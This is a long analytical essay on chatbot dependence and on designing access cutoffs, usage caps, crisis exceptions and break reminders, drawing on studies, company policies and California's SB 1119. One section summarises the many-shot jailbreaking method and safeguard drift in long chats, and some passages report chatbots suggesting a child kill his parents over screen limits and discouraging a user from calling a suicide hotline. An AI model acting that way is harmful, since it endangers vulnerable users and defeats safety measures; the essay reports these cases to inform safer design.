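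Two people might each talk to a chatbot at 3 a.m. every night for a month. One has a newborn, chats for twenty minutes during a feed and goes back to sleep. The other keeps going until five, has missed work twice and has tried to stop. The company could tell these two apart fairly well from the hour and length of their conversations, but those records would not distinguish the second person from a night-shift nurse who chats for two hours on her break and after work.

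The company would have to ask users in order to tell those apart. A short, optional set of questions could cover lost sleep, cancelled plans and failed attempts to cut down. Following Kirk and colleagues, the company could also ask separately whether people enjoy the conversations and how much they want the next one. If someone enjoys the conversations less over several weeks but increasingly wants to return, that is a better reason for concern than the number of hours. The answers would be sensitive, so the company should keep them away from the teams responsible for increasing use.

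## Learning from cases where access was cut off

Distress when a chatbot is unavailable is part of the definition of emotional dependence, but the trials so far provide little evidence about it because they rarely took a chatbot away from people who relied on it. Regulators, companies and technical faults have done this many times. Researchers can learn from these interruptions because users didn't choose them. In the ChatGPT trial, by contrast, lonely people may have decided to chat more. When a regulator blocks a service across a country, contented and unhappy users lose it on the same day, and researchers can compare them with people across the border who kept it.

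An interruption is still a poor model of a planned limit because it usually comes with little warning and takes everything away at once. Someone who finds a chatbot gone one morning may be reacting to the surprise, the company's conduct or the loss of old conversations. A closing time that users knew about when they signed up involves none of these.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late April. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria and France, more than 8,000 people in all. They reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

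That summary overstates the result. What halved was the chance of publishing a "release", a finished version of a program that others can download, and it fell only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of their activity showed no reliable change. Releases are also rare. The sample included roughly 960 Italians with an affiliation, and on an average day about 2.4 percent of such users published one:

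normal number per day: 960 × 0.024 ≈ 23

estimated drop per day: 960 × 0.012 ≈ 12

The famous halving therefore comes down to about a dozen fewer people publishing a release on each of two days.

A year later the same two economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covered over 36,000 users and four business days, added Spain to the comparison, used broader measures of output, and grouped people by the age of their account instead of by affiliation. Overall output did not change reliably, though Italians closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and requests). Among people with newer accounts, the chance of producing anything on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 23 percent, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

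Much of the original result was probably due to chance in a small sample. The two papers measured different things in different groups, which could explain their disagreement, but the second also includes figures for releases on the original two days. Across its larger sample, the probability of a release fell by only 0.17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. If affiliated users made up about half of that sample and their releases had fallen by 1.2 points, as in the first paper, the overall drop should have been around 0.6 points.

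Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that newer users did better without ChatGPT because it had been giving them faulty code and they couldn't spot the faults. They cite a test in which 52 percent of its answers to programming questions were wrong. ChatGPT may also have distracted them. Account age is a crude measure of experience, however. Coding models have also improved so much since 2023 that the same ban today could well have the opposite effect.

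Many Italians also looked for ways around the block. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-detect entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9 percent that week. GitHub's AI coding assistant, Copilot, remained available throughout. The ban is therefore evidence about the effects of losing one product for a few days, including the time people spent getting it back.

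### When promised help fails

A 2026 laboratory experiment looked at a much shorter interruption. Researchers gave 71 undergraduates timed verbal, quantitative and writing tasks based on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. One group worked without AI and another had ChatGPT throughout. The researchers promised ChatGPT to a third group, but then said an IT problem had made it unavailable.

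The third group wrote less and took longer than the students who had never expected AI. Afterwards, the researchers offered to let everyone improve their answers with an "advanced AI model" that gave wrong answers. Students who had lost ChatGPT were more likely to accept these wrong answers. The researchers call this short-term weakness "cognitive fragility".

The comparison is good because neither group had AI during the tasks and only one had expected it. However, the results are preliminary, and with about 24 students per group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of around 0.8 standard deviations. Students who had written less also had more to gain from replacing their answers, so accepting bad replacements doesn't necessarily mean their judgement had suffered. The experiment also lacked a condition that would be useful to designers, in which students knew from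 the start when the help would end.

*AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026) examines the worldwide ChatGPT outage of December 2024 through discussions on Reddit. People responded with frustration, jokes, anxiety and workarounds, and their reliance seemed to mix practical need with emotional attachment. Reddit discussions can't show how common any of these reactions was.

### Two weeks without AI, by agreement

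For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned participants to stop for either fourteen days or one, and blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce this. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done. Only 3.2 percent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

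Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, a small effect equivalent to moving from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their working hours, mood and general well-being did not detectably change. In their written answers, about 8 percent described turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. The effect on loneliness was larger for people with older accounts, but did not depend on how much time they normally spent with AI each day.

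Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This figure is less reliable because 76 percent of the two-week group answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66 percent of the one-day group. Participants also knew what they had given up, and some may have expected to feel more sociable without it.

This is the best evidence so far that access to a general-purpose assistant can affect people's social lives even when they don't use it for company. It doesn't support closing such an assistant at night, since participants lost it during the day too, when they might have asked a colleague instead.

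It also complicates the idea that losing access is harmful in itself. The participants lost more than the Italians did, because the block covered nearly every alternative, and on average they ended up slightly less lonely. But they had agreed to the break, knew when it would end and could expect to find their accounts unchanged. People who felt unable to go two weeks without ChatGPT would presumably have declined to take part, even for payment.

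### Losing a companion

People who lose a companion chatbot often describe it in very different terms. In the four best-known cases, they did not all lose the same thing:

| Case | What users lost | Could they still chat at any hour? | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Erotic role-play and, for many, the companion's familiar manner | Yes | None |
| Soulmate | The whole app | No | About a week |
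| GPT-4o, August 2025 | One model, which OpenAI replaced with GPT-5 | Yes, with the new model | Some users said they had no chance to say goodbye |
| Character.AI, November 2025 | Open-ended chat, for users under 18 | No | About four weeks |

Replika removed erotic role-play after the Italian data protection authority objected that minors could reach sexual content. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now replied "let's change the subject". De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from the weeks before and after the change in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. Posts containing terms related to mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13 percent) to 63 (0.65 percent), and posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. In March, Replika let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

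OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o set off a similar protest. One user, quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), wrote a farewell to "Hugh", their name for the model, and wished they'd had a chance to say goodbye. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collects comments in Japanese and English from people who felt they had lost a friend and from people who just found the new model worse at some tasks. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, then announced that developers would lose access to it in February 2026.

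In both cases the chatbot still answered at once, day or night. People grieved a change in what it said and how it spoke, so these episodes are weak evidence about limits on hours or minutes of use. They do suggest that constant availability is not enough to sustain a relationship if the chatbot's character changes.

When Soulmate closed, its users lost access altogether. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Banks, who collected written accounts from 58 users around the time of the shutdown. Most found it emotionally complicated, and many called it a death, some literally. Users tried to rebuild their companions on other platforms.

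Character.AI's case is the closest of the four to a planned reduction in access. The company announced in late October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, and first put them on a shrinking daily allowance, as Fortune (2025) reported. Teenagers had less than a month's warning, although Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025) describes it as months. The company gave them time to download their chats and worked with two support services. Even so, one teenager wrote that they had cried for days, and a 13-year-old said she was losing her memories with the bots. Another had used the app for comfort when friends and a therapist weren't available, which is the benefit round-the-clock access is supposed to provide.

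Some of the young people in the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied accepted the need for age limits but thought this one was too broad. They wanted the platform to block sexual content but keep allowing emotional and creative uses.

It is unclear how many teenagers stopped using companion chatbots because of the ban. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that signing up to Character.AI with a false age is easy and that, anecdotally, young people still get in. None of these studies followed individual teenagers to see whether they slept more, saw friends or moved to another app, so they don't show whether the ban did more good than harm.

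### Thirty disruptions compared

In the broadest comparison, Do and colleagues identified 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or ended a chatbot that people used for companionship. Seven of these restricted how much people could chat or how much of their history they could keep. Chai, for example, tested showing users only the last fourteen days of their conversations. Companies imposed five of the seven restrictions for commercial reasons and two for safety.

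For 19 of the 30 events, the researchers had enough Reddit data to compare the 90 days before with the two weeks after, using unrelated forums to account for general trends. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose immediately by about 10 percent, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts by about 11 percent, though the latter estimate is also compatible with no increase.

These are changes in what people posted, which may differ from how users felt. After the Replika update, posts per day rose from 93 to 374, according to De Freitas and colleagues. If upset users start posting and contented ones don't, the share of distressed posts rises even if nobody's mental health has worsened. For most kinds of change, Do and colleagues included only cases where a backlash was already documented, so their average is weak evidence about changes that users accepted quietly.

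The differences between events are more useful for planning. Distress rose more when the change took away something that people needed to continue the relationship. It also rose more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old version. The immediate increase in the odds of a lonely post was 49 percent larger without such help, with a plausible range from 7 to 108 percent. That difference then shrank by about 0.038 a day on the logarithmic scale that the researchers used, from a starting value of 0.40:

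0.40 / 0.038 ≈ 10.5 days

The extra loneliness in posts would therefore have disappeared in about a week and a half. Companies that offered help may also have differed in other ways, such as by being more considerate in general, so the help may have caused only part of the improvement.

Poor communication beforehand made no detectable difference to the immediate reaction, but expressions of depression then followed a worse course over the two weeks. The study covered 19 events and recorded communication only as yes or no, so it could easily have missed an immediate benefit of good communication.

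### How to reduce access with less harm

Advance notice takes little effort, and some experimental evidence supports it. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss if they knew beforehand that an immersive conversation with an AI would end, particularly if they were more attached to it. Still, Soulmate's users had a week's notice, and many experienced the loss as a death. Companies should tell users what will change, when, and whether the change is permanent. Chai's users learned of one of the app's limits only when they reached it mid-conversation.

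People who have lost an AI companion need to know whether it can come back. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, about 160 users of AI companions imagined an update that made their companion cold and uninterested. The mourning they expected to feel averaged 51 on a 100-point scale, or 39 if the company let them switch back. But *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that users who believe a change is reversible can get stuck in repeated attempts to fix it, while those who end the relationship themselves find more closure. A company should therefore offer a real way back or say plainly that there isn't one, rather than hint vaguely that it may restore a feature later, which could be the worst choice.

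Users should be able to export their conversations before they lose access. Inflection let users of its chatbot Pi do this when it turned to business customers. Many people fear losing their old conversations as well as the chatbot, and an export preserves the conversations even when the chatbot is no longer available. It also makes it easier to rebuild the companion elsewhere. That is a reasonable choice for an adult, but a company that removes access to protect children should expect some of them to take their chats to a service with fewer safeguards.

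The case for tapering rests mostly on common sense. Reducing access over a few weeks gives people time to find other companionship and lets the company notice who is struggling, but it could also prolong the distress. Character.AI cut access in stages, but without a similar group that lost everything at once, its experience can't show whether the stages helped.

Support should be in place before the change and continue for at least two weeks afterward, because the reactions Do and colleagues measured were often strongest at the start. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that California's health department was asked to warn parents about the weeks after Character.AI's cut-off. Many parents didn't know their children used chatbots, so a message inside the app would not have reached them.

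Suppose a company decides that its companion chatbot will stop answering between midnight and 6 a.m. It could apply the rule to new accounts first, because those users haven't formed a habit of talking to it at night. It could give existing users a month's notice and start their cutoff at 2 a.m., without changing the companion's memory or manner. The company should also ask a sample of existing users, before and after the change, how they sleep and what they do at 1 a.m. Otherwise, if many have moved to a competitor that answers all night, the company could mistake the drop in its own overnight usage for success.

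## Setting limits on sessions and daily use

A usage cap limits how much people can talk to a chatbot but lets them choose the hours, unlike a midnight closing time. Caps are common in AI products, but most exist to save computing power, and users can often raise them by paying more. Caps meant to protect users are rarer. California will require one for children from July 2027.

Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing chatbot users whose use was capped with users who had no cap. Anyone setting a limit has to rely on studies of games and phones and on their own usage records. The way models behave in long conversations is a separate argument for short sessions.

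### What a cap counts, and who can lift it

A usage cap can count minutes, messages or computation. Parents find minutes easiest to understand, but the designer has to decide which minutes count. Leaving a chat open unattended isn't use, and waiting for the model to answer arguably isn't either. GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort takes about 200 seconds to begin an answer, so if waiting counted, eighteen questions would use up about an hour.

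Counting messages avoids this problem, but it treats "thanks" the same as a page of text and encourages people to pack several requests into one message. Measuring computing use tracks the company's costs, which users can hardly predict.

There may be better ways to spot trouble than any of these units. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a survey of young adults, found that how often people turned to a chatbot and how their use had changed over time seemed to be more useful signs of dependence than how long they stayed. The survey relied on self-reports, but it suggests that someone who opens the app thirty times a day for two minutes each time may need more attention than someone who writes a story for an hour every evening. A daily cap on minutes would treat them alike, since both spend an hour a day.

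The period a limit covers matters as much as the unit it is measured in. A weekly allowance of fourteen hours permits two hours every evening or all fourteen on Sunday. Short periods prevent binges but restrict people whose use is uneven, such as a student in exam week.

Caps also differ in firmness. At the limit, a product can stop completely, carry on with a weaker model or let the user override the limit after a delay. The person with the power to lift the limit could be the user, a parent, an employer or anyone willing to pay.

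### Limits that save computing

Anthropic gives most paying Claude users two usage allowances, one that resets five hours after the user's first message and one that resets weekly. How quickly people use them up depends on things like conversation length, the model and the effort setting. Anthropic says it may adjust the limits to manage capacity and keep access fair.

The company announced the weekly limit in July 2025, in a message quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI. It expected the limit to affect less than 5 percent of subscribers. Some customers had been running its coding tool around the clock, and one on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Subscribers who reach a limit today can continue at pay-as-you-go prices, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*.

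OpenAI has similar limits on its tools for office work and coding. It estimates that a Plus subscriber can send 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in five hours. The range is presumably wide because one message can start anything from a quick correction to a long job. Android Authority reports that OpenAI had dropped the five-hour limit for these subscribers and brought it back in August 2026. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs the products, said that restoring the limit would help manage computing and that casual users had been using up their weekly allowance by accident. So a shorter window can help people pace themselves even when its main purpose is to save money.

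Under rules that OpenAI (2026) published in September, Plus subscribers can speak with ChatGPT for up to three hours a day, those paying $100 a month for up to fifteen, and those paying $200 for as long as they like. A limit meant to protect users' wellbeing would not rise to fifteen hours a day for those who pay more.

OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced unlimited text chats for free users in August. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) notes that limits remain on images, file uploads, voice and other features, and that free users may see advertisements. The default model for free users is now GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes as the fastest and cheapest of its family.

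Limits based on cost tend to restrict the wrong people if the aim is to protect users. A programmer may run out of allowance early in the working day, while someone who spends the whole night typing about a breakup reaches no limit because those messages cost little to process. Any protection these limits gave heavy users of chat was accidental, and it disappears as text gets cheaper to generate.

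| Limit | Unit | Period | At the limit | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, most paid plans | Computing | Five hours and a week | Use stops until the reset | The user, by paying |
| GPT-6 Pro on the $200 plan | Use of one model | Week | ChatGPT switches to a less capable model | Nobody before the reset |
| ChatGPT Voice on Plus | Hours | Day | Voice use stops | The user, by moving to a dearer plan |
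| California's default for children | Minutes | Session and day | Chat stops | Only a parent |

### Time limits for children

Before Character.AI banned under-18s from talking to its chatbots, it gave them a shrinking daily allowance that started at two hours, as Nolan reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025). The allowance lasted less than four weeks, so it provides almost no evidence about a permanent two-hour limit. The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026 (Harrison Dupré, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, 2026), and outsiders may never see its records of what teenagers did during those weeks.

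Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing the company, told Fortune that the changes left the features that foster dependence in place, for adults as well as children. A time limit does not change how a chatbot behaves during the permitted two hours.

California's governor approved SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, gives companies until 1 July 2027 to apply these default settings to users under 18:

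- a limit of one hour for "a single continuous usage session"
- a limit of two hours a day, counted across all the companion chatbots that the company controls
- no push notifications
- no use of earlier conversations in later ones, with some exceptions from the age of 16.

Only a parent who has linked an account can change the defaults, whether to loosen or tighten them. A company can avoid checking ages by applying the settings to everyone, but it may then lift them only for people it actually knows to be adults. Some adults may therefore have a two-hour limit until they show that they are adults. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

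The law covers more than products sold for companionship. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) quotes the definition, which includes AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Customer service bots and video game characters are among the exemptions. A general assistant such as ChatGPT may well qualify. If it does, a fifteen-year-old who spends two hours on maths homework with it will be unable to use it for anything else that day, unless a parent has changed the setting.

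SB 1119 also does not define a session or specify how long a break must last before a new one can begin, so companies will have to decide. If a one-minute pause is enough, the hourly limit will work much like a reminder. The daily limit is firmer, but it applies to each company separately, so a child using apps from three companies could chat for six hours a day.

The June draft the committee was reviewing would have blocked push notifications only at specified hours. The final version turns them off by default all day. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the draft unless legislators made it less prescriptive and burdensome.

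OpenAI's tools for teenagers are looser so far. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) describes "Quiet Hours", when ChatGPT is unavailable. Teenagers or their parents set these hours, which don't limit the amount of use at other times. After 90 minutes of use within three hours, teenagers get a reminder to take a break, which they can ignore.

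### What a two-hour cap changes

Suppose ten people use a chatbot for 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 30, 45, 60, 150 and 240 minutes a day, or 585 minutes in all. A two-hour cap affects only the last two. It removes 30 minutes from one and 120 from the other:

30 + 120 = 150 minutes, or 26 percent of the total

Average use falls from 58.5 to 43.5 minutes, while the median stays at 25. A company could report that its cap had cut average use by a quarter, even though eight of the ten people would not have noticed the cap.

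Now suppose that half the removed minutes move to another chatbot:

| Minutes per day | No cap | Cap, nothing moves | Cap, half moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in the capped app | 585 | 435 | 435 |
| Everyone, in all chatbots | 585 | 435 | 510 |
| Heaviest user, in all chatbots | 240 | 120 | 180 |
| Second heaviest, in all chatbots | 150 | 120 | 135 |
| Median user, in all chatbots | 25 | 25 | 25 |

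Total use has now fallen by 13 percent, but the company's records still show a 26 percent drop. Both heavy users are still above two hours a day, which the company can't know unless it asks them.

A lower cap would affect more people, most of whom may not need it. A 30-minute cap would affect four of the ten and remove 375 minutes of use. Two of those four use the chatbot for an hour or less, and nothing in the figures suggests that they have a problem.

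A session limit can reduce use even less than a daily one. If the heaviest user has to pause for five minutes after each hour, four hours of chat include three pauses and end fifteen minutes later, with no change in total use. The pauses might still help by giving the person a chance to notice how late it is, but that benefit would come from the interruption rather than from the cap on session length.

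### Evidence from games and phones

The largest test of a legal time limit took place in China. From November 2019, the country limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) studied the results in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*. Their records covered about 7 billion hours of play from 2.4 billion accounts, all in games that used software from the company Unity.

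Heavy play, which the researchers defined as more than four hours a day on six days a week, did not become rarer after the rule took effect. An account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week as before. They had decided in advance that any change smaller than twofold was too small to matter in practice, so they didn't interpret this as a real increase.

Unity's records did not show players' ages, so the study is weak evidence about how the rule affected children, though people often cite it as proof that time limits on children fail. If minors made up a fifth of heavy players, a rule that stopped all of them would cut heavy play by only 20 percent, and a modest rise among adults could hide that drop. The study is good evidence that the rule didn't change Chinese gaming as a whole. China tightened the rule in 2021, to one hour on Fridays, weekends and holidays, but the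 study did not cover that change.

The evidence is better for limits that people set for themselves. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and gave some of them an app for setting daily limits on other apps. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so users couldn't raise it when the time ran out, though some could postpone it for a while. These users weren't paid to cut down, but over twelve weeks they spent 22 minutes a day (16 percent) less on social media, video and web browsing than people without the feature.

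The researchers paid another group to use the same apps less for about three weeks. That group's use fell by 39 percent while the payments lasted and stayed somewhat lower for weeks afterwards. A temporary limit may therefore weaken a habit, which would be a reason to offer chatbot users a two-week limit as well as a permanent one.

Even a short pause before an app opens can reduce use. When people open an app they have selected in advance, the app "one sec" makes them wait and take a breath, then asks whether they still want to continue. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks and found that they decided not to continue in 36 percent of cases. By the end, they were also trying to open the selected apps 37 percent less often than in the first week.

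Everyone in this group had installed the app because they wanted to cut down, and there was no comparison group, so some might have cut down anyway. In a separate experiment with 500 people, the researchers tested the parts of the design. The option to turn back had the strongest effect and the delay also helped, but a message encouraging people to reflect did not.

Of these results, the finding on self-chosen limits probably applies best to chatbots, because it depends mainly on people wanting to use something less than they do. A pause on opening the app also looks promising for people who check a chatbot dozens of times a day. Unlike a deliberate delay before every reply, it would occur once per visit and wouldn't interrupt the conversation.

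Children can use adults' accounts to get past any age-based limit on chatbots, just as they can with games in China.

How easily users can switch is harder to judge. Someone who leaves Instagram loses touch with friends still on it, while a student who reaches a limit in one homework assistant can open another within a minute. An AI companion with a year of shared history is much harder to replace.

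None of the three studies shows that limiting chatbot use would make people happier. Reducing phone time is a fairly straightforward goal for someone who has asked to do it. But the time cut from a chatbot might include a practice interview or a housebound person's only conversation that day.

### Why long conversations are a separate problem

The other argument for short sessions is that safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations, which matters whether or not heavy use is bad for people. OpenAI acknowledged this problem with its own safeguards in an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned wanting to die, but after many more messages give an answer that went against its training.

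A likely reason is that a model uses the whole conversation each time it writes a reply. The earlier messages act partly as examples of how to continue, and as they accumulate, they can outweigh what the model learned in safety training. Anil and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, produced this effect deliberately in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). They filled a prompt with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then asked a harmful question of their own. The models complied more often as the number of examples increased.

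If a chatbot agrees two hundred times with a lonely person's hopeless view of their life during a six-hour conversation, those replies may act as examples that lead it to keep agreeing, even though the person isn't attacking the system. The models in that experiment are now old, and it is unclear how much the problem has shrunk since then. A company can find out by testing its safeguards at message 300 as well as at message 3.

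If long conversations are the danger, a time limit is a clumsy remedy. At one exchange a minute, an hour's session contains 60 exchanges. Someone who returns to the same conversation for two hours every day accumulates far more:

2 × 60 × 7 = 840 exchanges in a week

That person never exceeds California's daily limit, yet their conversation is fourteen times as long as the one-hour session. SB 1119 partly addresses this by letting companies turn on memory by default for users aged 16 and over only if they guard against "degradation" of their child safety measures. The law lists limits on multiturn conversations as one possible control. But it lets companies store these users' past conversations for them to continue, so a 17-year-old could reach the hourly limit, take a break and resume the same long conversation. According to the committee's summary, the June draft limited time on "a single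 conversation", which is closer to the limit this argument supports.

Some chatbot conversations used to end when they reached the limit of how much text the model could hold. Anthropic still distinguishes this length limit from its usage limits, but for many users Claude now summarises earlier messages as a conversation nears the limit, then continues. This is convenient for someone working on a big project. In a distressing conversation, a summary might remove some of the drift that has built up, or it might omit the user's mention of having saved up pills.

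A more direct remedy is to restart the conversation without sending the user away. After a set number of exchanges, the system could begin a fresh context with a short summary that always includes any sign of risk. A second model that has not taken part in the conversation could check the latest replies against the company's rules. If tests show that these measures keep safeguards working, protecting those safeguards becomes a much weaker reason for short sessions, and the company can set its time limits on other grounds.

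### How people get round a limit, and how limits misfire

The easiest way to get around an age-based limit is to give a false age. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about Character.AI's planned age checks as soon as the company announced its ban. OpenAI uses AI to estimate ages and applies its teenage settings to people it suspects are under 18, whatever birth date they entered. This catches some false dates but will also misjudge some adults, who then need a way to correct the mistake. A stricter check would require more personal information from everyone.

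People also learn the rules of a cap and plan around them. Claude's five-hour window begins with the first message, so a user who intends to work from ten until three could send a trivial message at seven. The allowance would then reset at noon, partway through the work. Such planning does little harm when the cap is meant to save computing power.

Users can defeat the purpose of a protective daily cap by planning around its reset time. If a two-hour limit resets at midnight, a teenager can chat from ten at night until two in the morning, with only the pauses that the session limit requires. Resetting at four or five in the morning would prevent this, if local law allows companies to count days that way.

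Some people may treat an allowance as a target. A teenager who normally chats for forty minutes and sees a timer with eighty minutes left may feel entitled to use them. A company can reduce this risk by showing the remaining time only near the end, while letting users look it up earlier.

Session limits can cause problems in the last few minutes. Someone with four minutes left may accept a bad answer because there is no time to question it. Therapists know a related pattern, in which clients wait until the end of a session to mention what matters most. A warning ten or fifteen minutes before the end lets people save their work or raise the difficult subject while there is still time to discuss it. The designer can also show the model how much time is left, so that it doesn't begin a long exercise or ask a searching question just before the chat closes.

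A companion chatbot can also undermine a time limit by what it says to the user. Nolan describes a lawsuit against Character.AI alleging that a chatbot suggested to a young user that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. SB 1119 requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from urging children to get round parental controls, hide their use or skip breaks. Any company that sets a limit should test how its characters respond when a user complains about it.

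### Exceptions, and what happens in a crisis

Ordinary exceptions to time limits are fairly easy to design. A single ten-minute extension each day lets an adult finish a task without becoming a larger allowance. A person who types with a switch or an eye tracker may need an hour for a conversation that takes others ten minutes, so a limit in minutes is unfair to them. They should be able to get more time without sending medical proof. Parents need a simple way to give a child an extra hour before an exam. Limits for adults are more controversial because they raise objections about paternalism, but they are easier to defend when users set them themselves.

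Time limits are harder to apply in a crisis. If a user writes at minute 59 that they want to die, closing the chat at minute 60 could feel like one more rejection. SB 1119 requires companies to refer such users to a crisis service and, when a threat is credible and imminent, to notify a parent or help the child connect to a helpline directly. It makes no exception to the time limits, so it is uncertain how a regulator would treat a company that let a child's conversation run over in an emergency.

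An automatic exception needs a system that detects crises, and such a system will make mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people reach their limit one evening and 20 of them are in crisis. A detector that catches 90 percent of crises and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would produce:

crises detected: 20 × 0.90 = 18

false alarms: 9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100

crises missed: 20 − 18 = 2

Only about 15 percent of the people who got an exception would be in crisis. That is acceptable if the exception is a few extra minutes and a helpline number, because giving these to 100 people by mistake does little harm. The same accuracy would be a bad basis for locking accounts or calling the police. Since the detector misses two people in crisis, the helpline has to appear on the closing screen for everyone.

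Extra time with the same chatbot may not be what the person needs, because its safeguards may be weakest at the end of a long session. Some characters are dangerous from the start. In her earlier reporting on Character.AI, Harrison Dupré found one that acted offended when she said she wanted human help and discouraged her from contacting a suicide hotline. An exception to the limit that kept such a conversation open would make things worse.

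The system should therefore hand the user over to something simpler, such as a new conversation with a separately tested crisis assistant that says what is happening, offers to connect the user to a trained person, and stays available until they have reached one or chosen to leave. This assistant should also work when the user has used up a paid allowance, since a limit set to save computing can cut someone off just as abruptly. The system should not bring back the companion character, because a teenager could then learn that mentioning suicide gets them another half hour with it. The user should still be able to read the old conversation afterwards, in case they want to show any of it to whoever helps them.

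## Handling breaks, goodbyes and messages the system sends first

Most conversations with a chatbot end long before any time limit, because the user has what they came for, has to leave or falls asleep. Designers still decide whether the system suggests a break during the conversation, how it responds to a goodbye, and whether it messages the user unprompted the next day.

### What a break reminder can do

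In August 2025, OpenAI added a pop-up to ChatGPT that appears during long sessions with the question "is this a good time for a break?" According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the aim was to keep users in control of their time. The announcement didn't specify how long a session has to last before the pop-up appears or give evidence that anyone stops because of it. OpenAI said only that it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear.

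The pop-up has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither offers to end the session. That may matter, because the most effective part of the phone app "one sec" was its option to turn back. A button that saves and closes the conversation would be closer to that option.

Gambling companies have used similar pop-ups for years. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) compared two messages shown to players who had reached 1,000 games in a row. After the simple message, 0.67 percent of players stopped, compared with 1.39 percent after a longer one, which added that few people play that long and that the odds don't improve with time. The longer message roughly doubled the share who stopped, but nearly everyone kept playing. Chatbot users have no losses to win back, so more of them might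 stop, but the result is a reason not to expect much from a pop-up alone.

A company can easily make its own reminder look more effective than it is. Imagine that it shows the reminder in a random half of the sessions that reach 90 minutes:

| | Sessions | Ended within five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| With reminder | 10,000 | 1,800 |
| Without reminder | 10,000 | 1,500 |

The reminder ended only 3 sessions in 100. The company could truthfully announce that 18 percent of people took a break after seeing it, but 15 percent would have stopped anyway. Some of the people who stopped because of it may also have been back ten minutes later.

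Reminders triggered by long sessions also miss most users. Even the heaviest user in the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues averaged less than half an hour a day, so a reminder after two or three hours would rarely if ever have appeared. People who open the app often but briefly would never see one.

### The intervals that laws require

China's rules for companion services set the shortest fixed interval between reminders among the laws discussed here. Article 18 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026; title from a law firm's Japanese translation) requires a reminder about usage time after every two hours of continuous use. The company can put the reminder in a pop-up or in the conversation. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026.

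The same article also requires the company to remind users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction that an AI is producing the content, using a pop-up or something equally noticeable. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), an English summary for the law firm's clients, lists both this and the two-hour reminder as duties towards such users, but in the full text the two-hour reminder applies to everyone.

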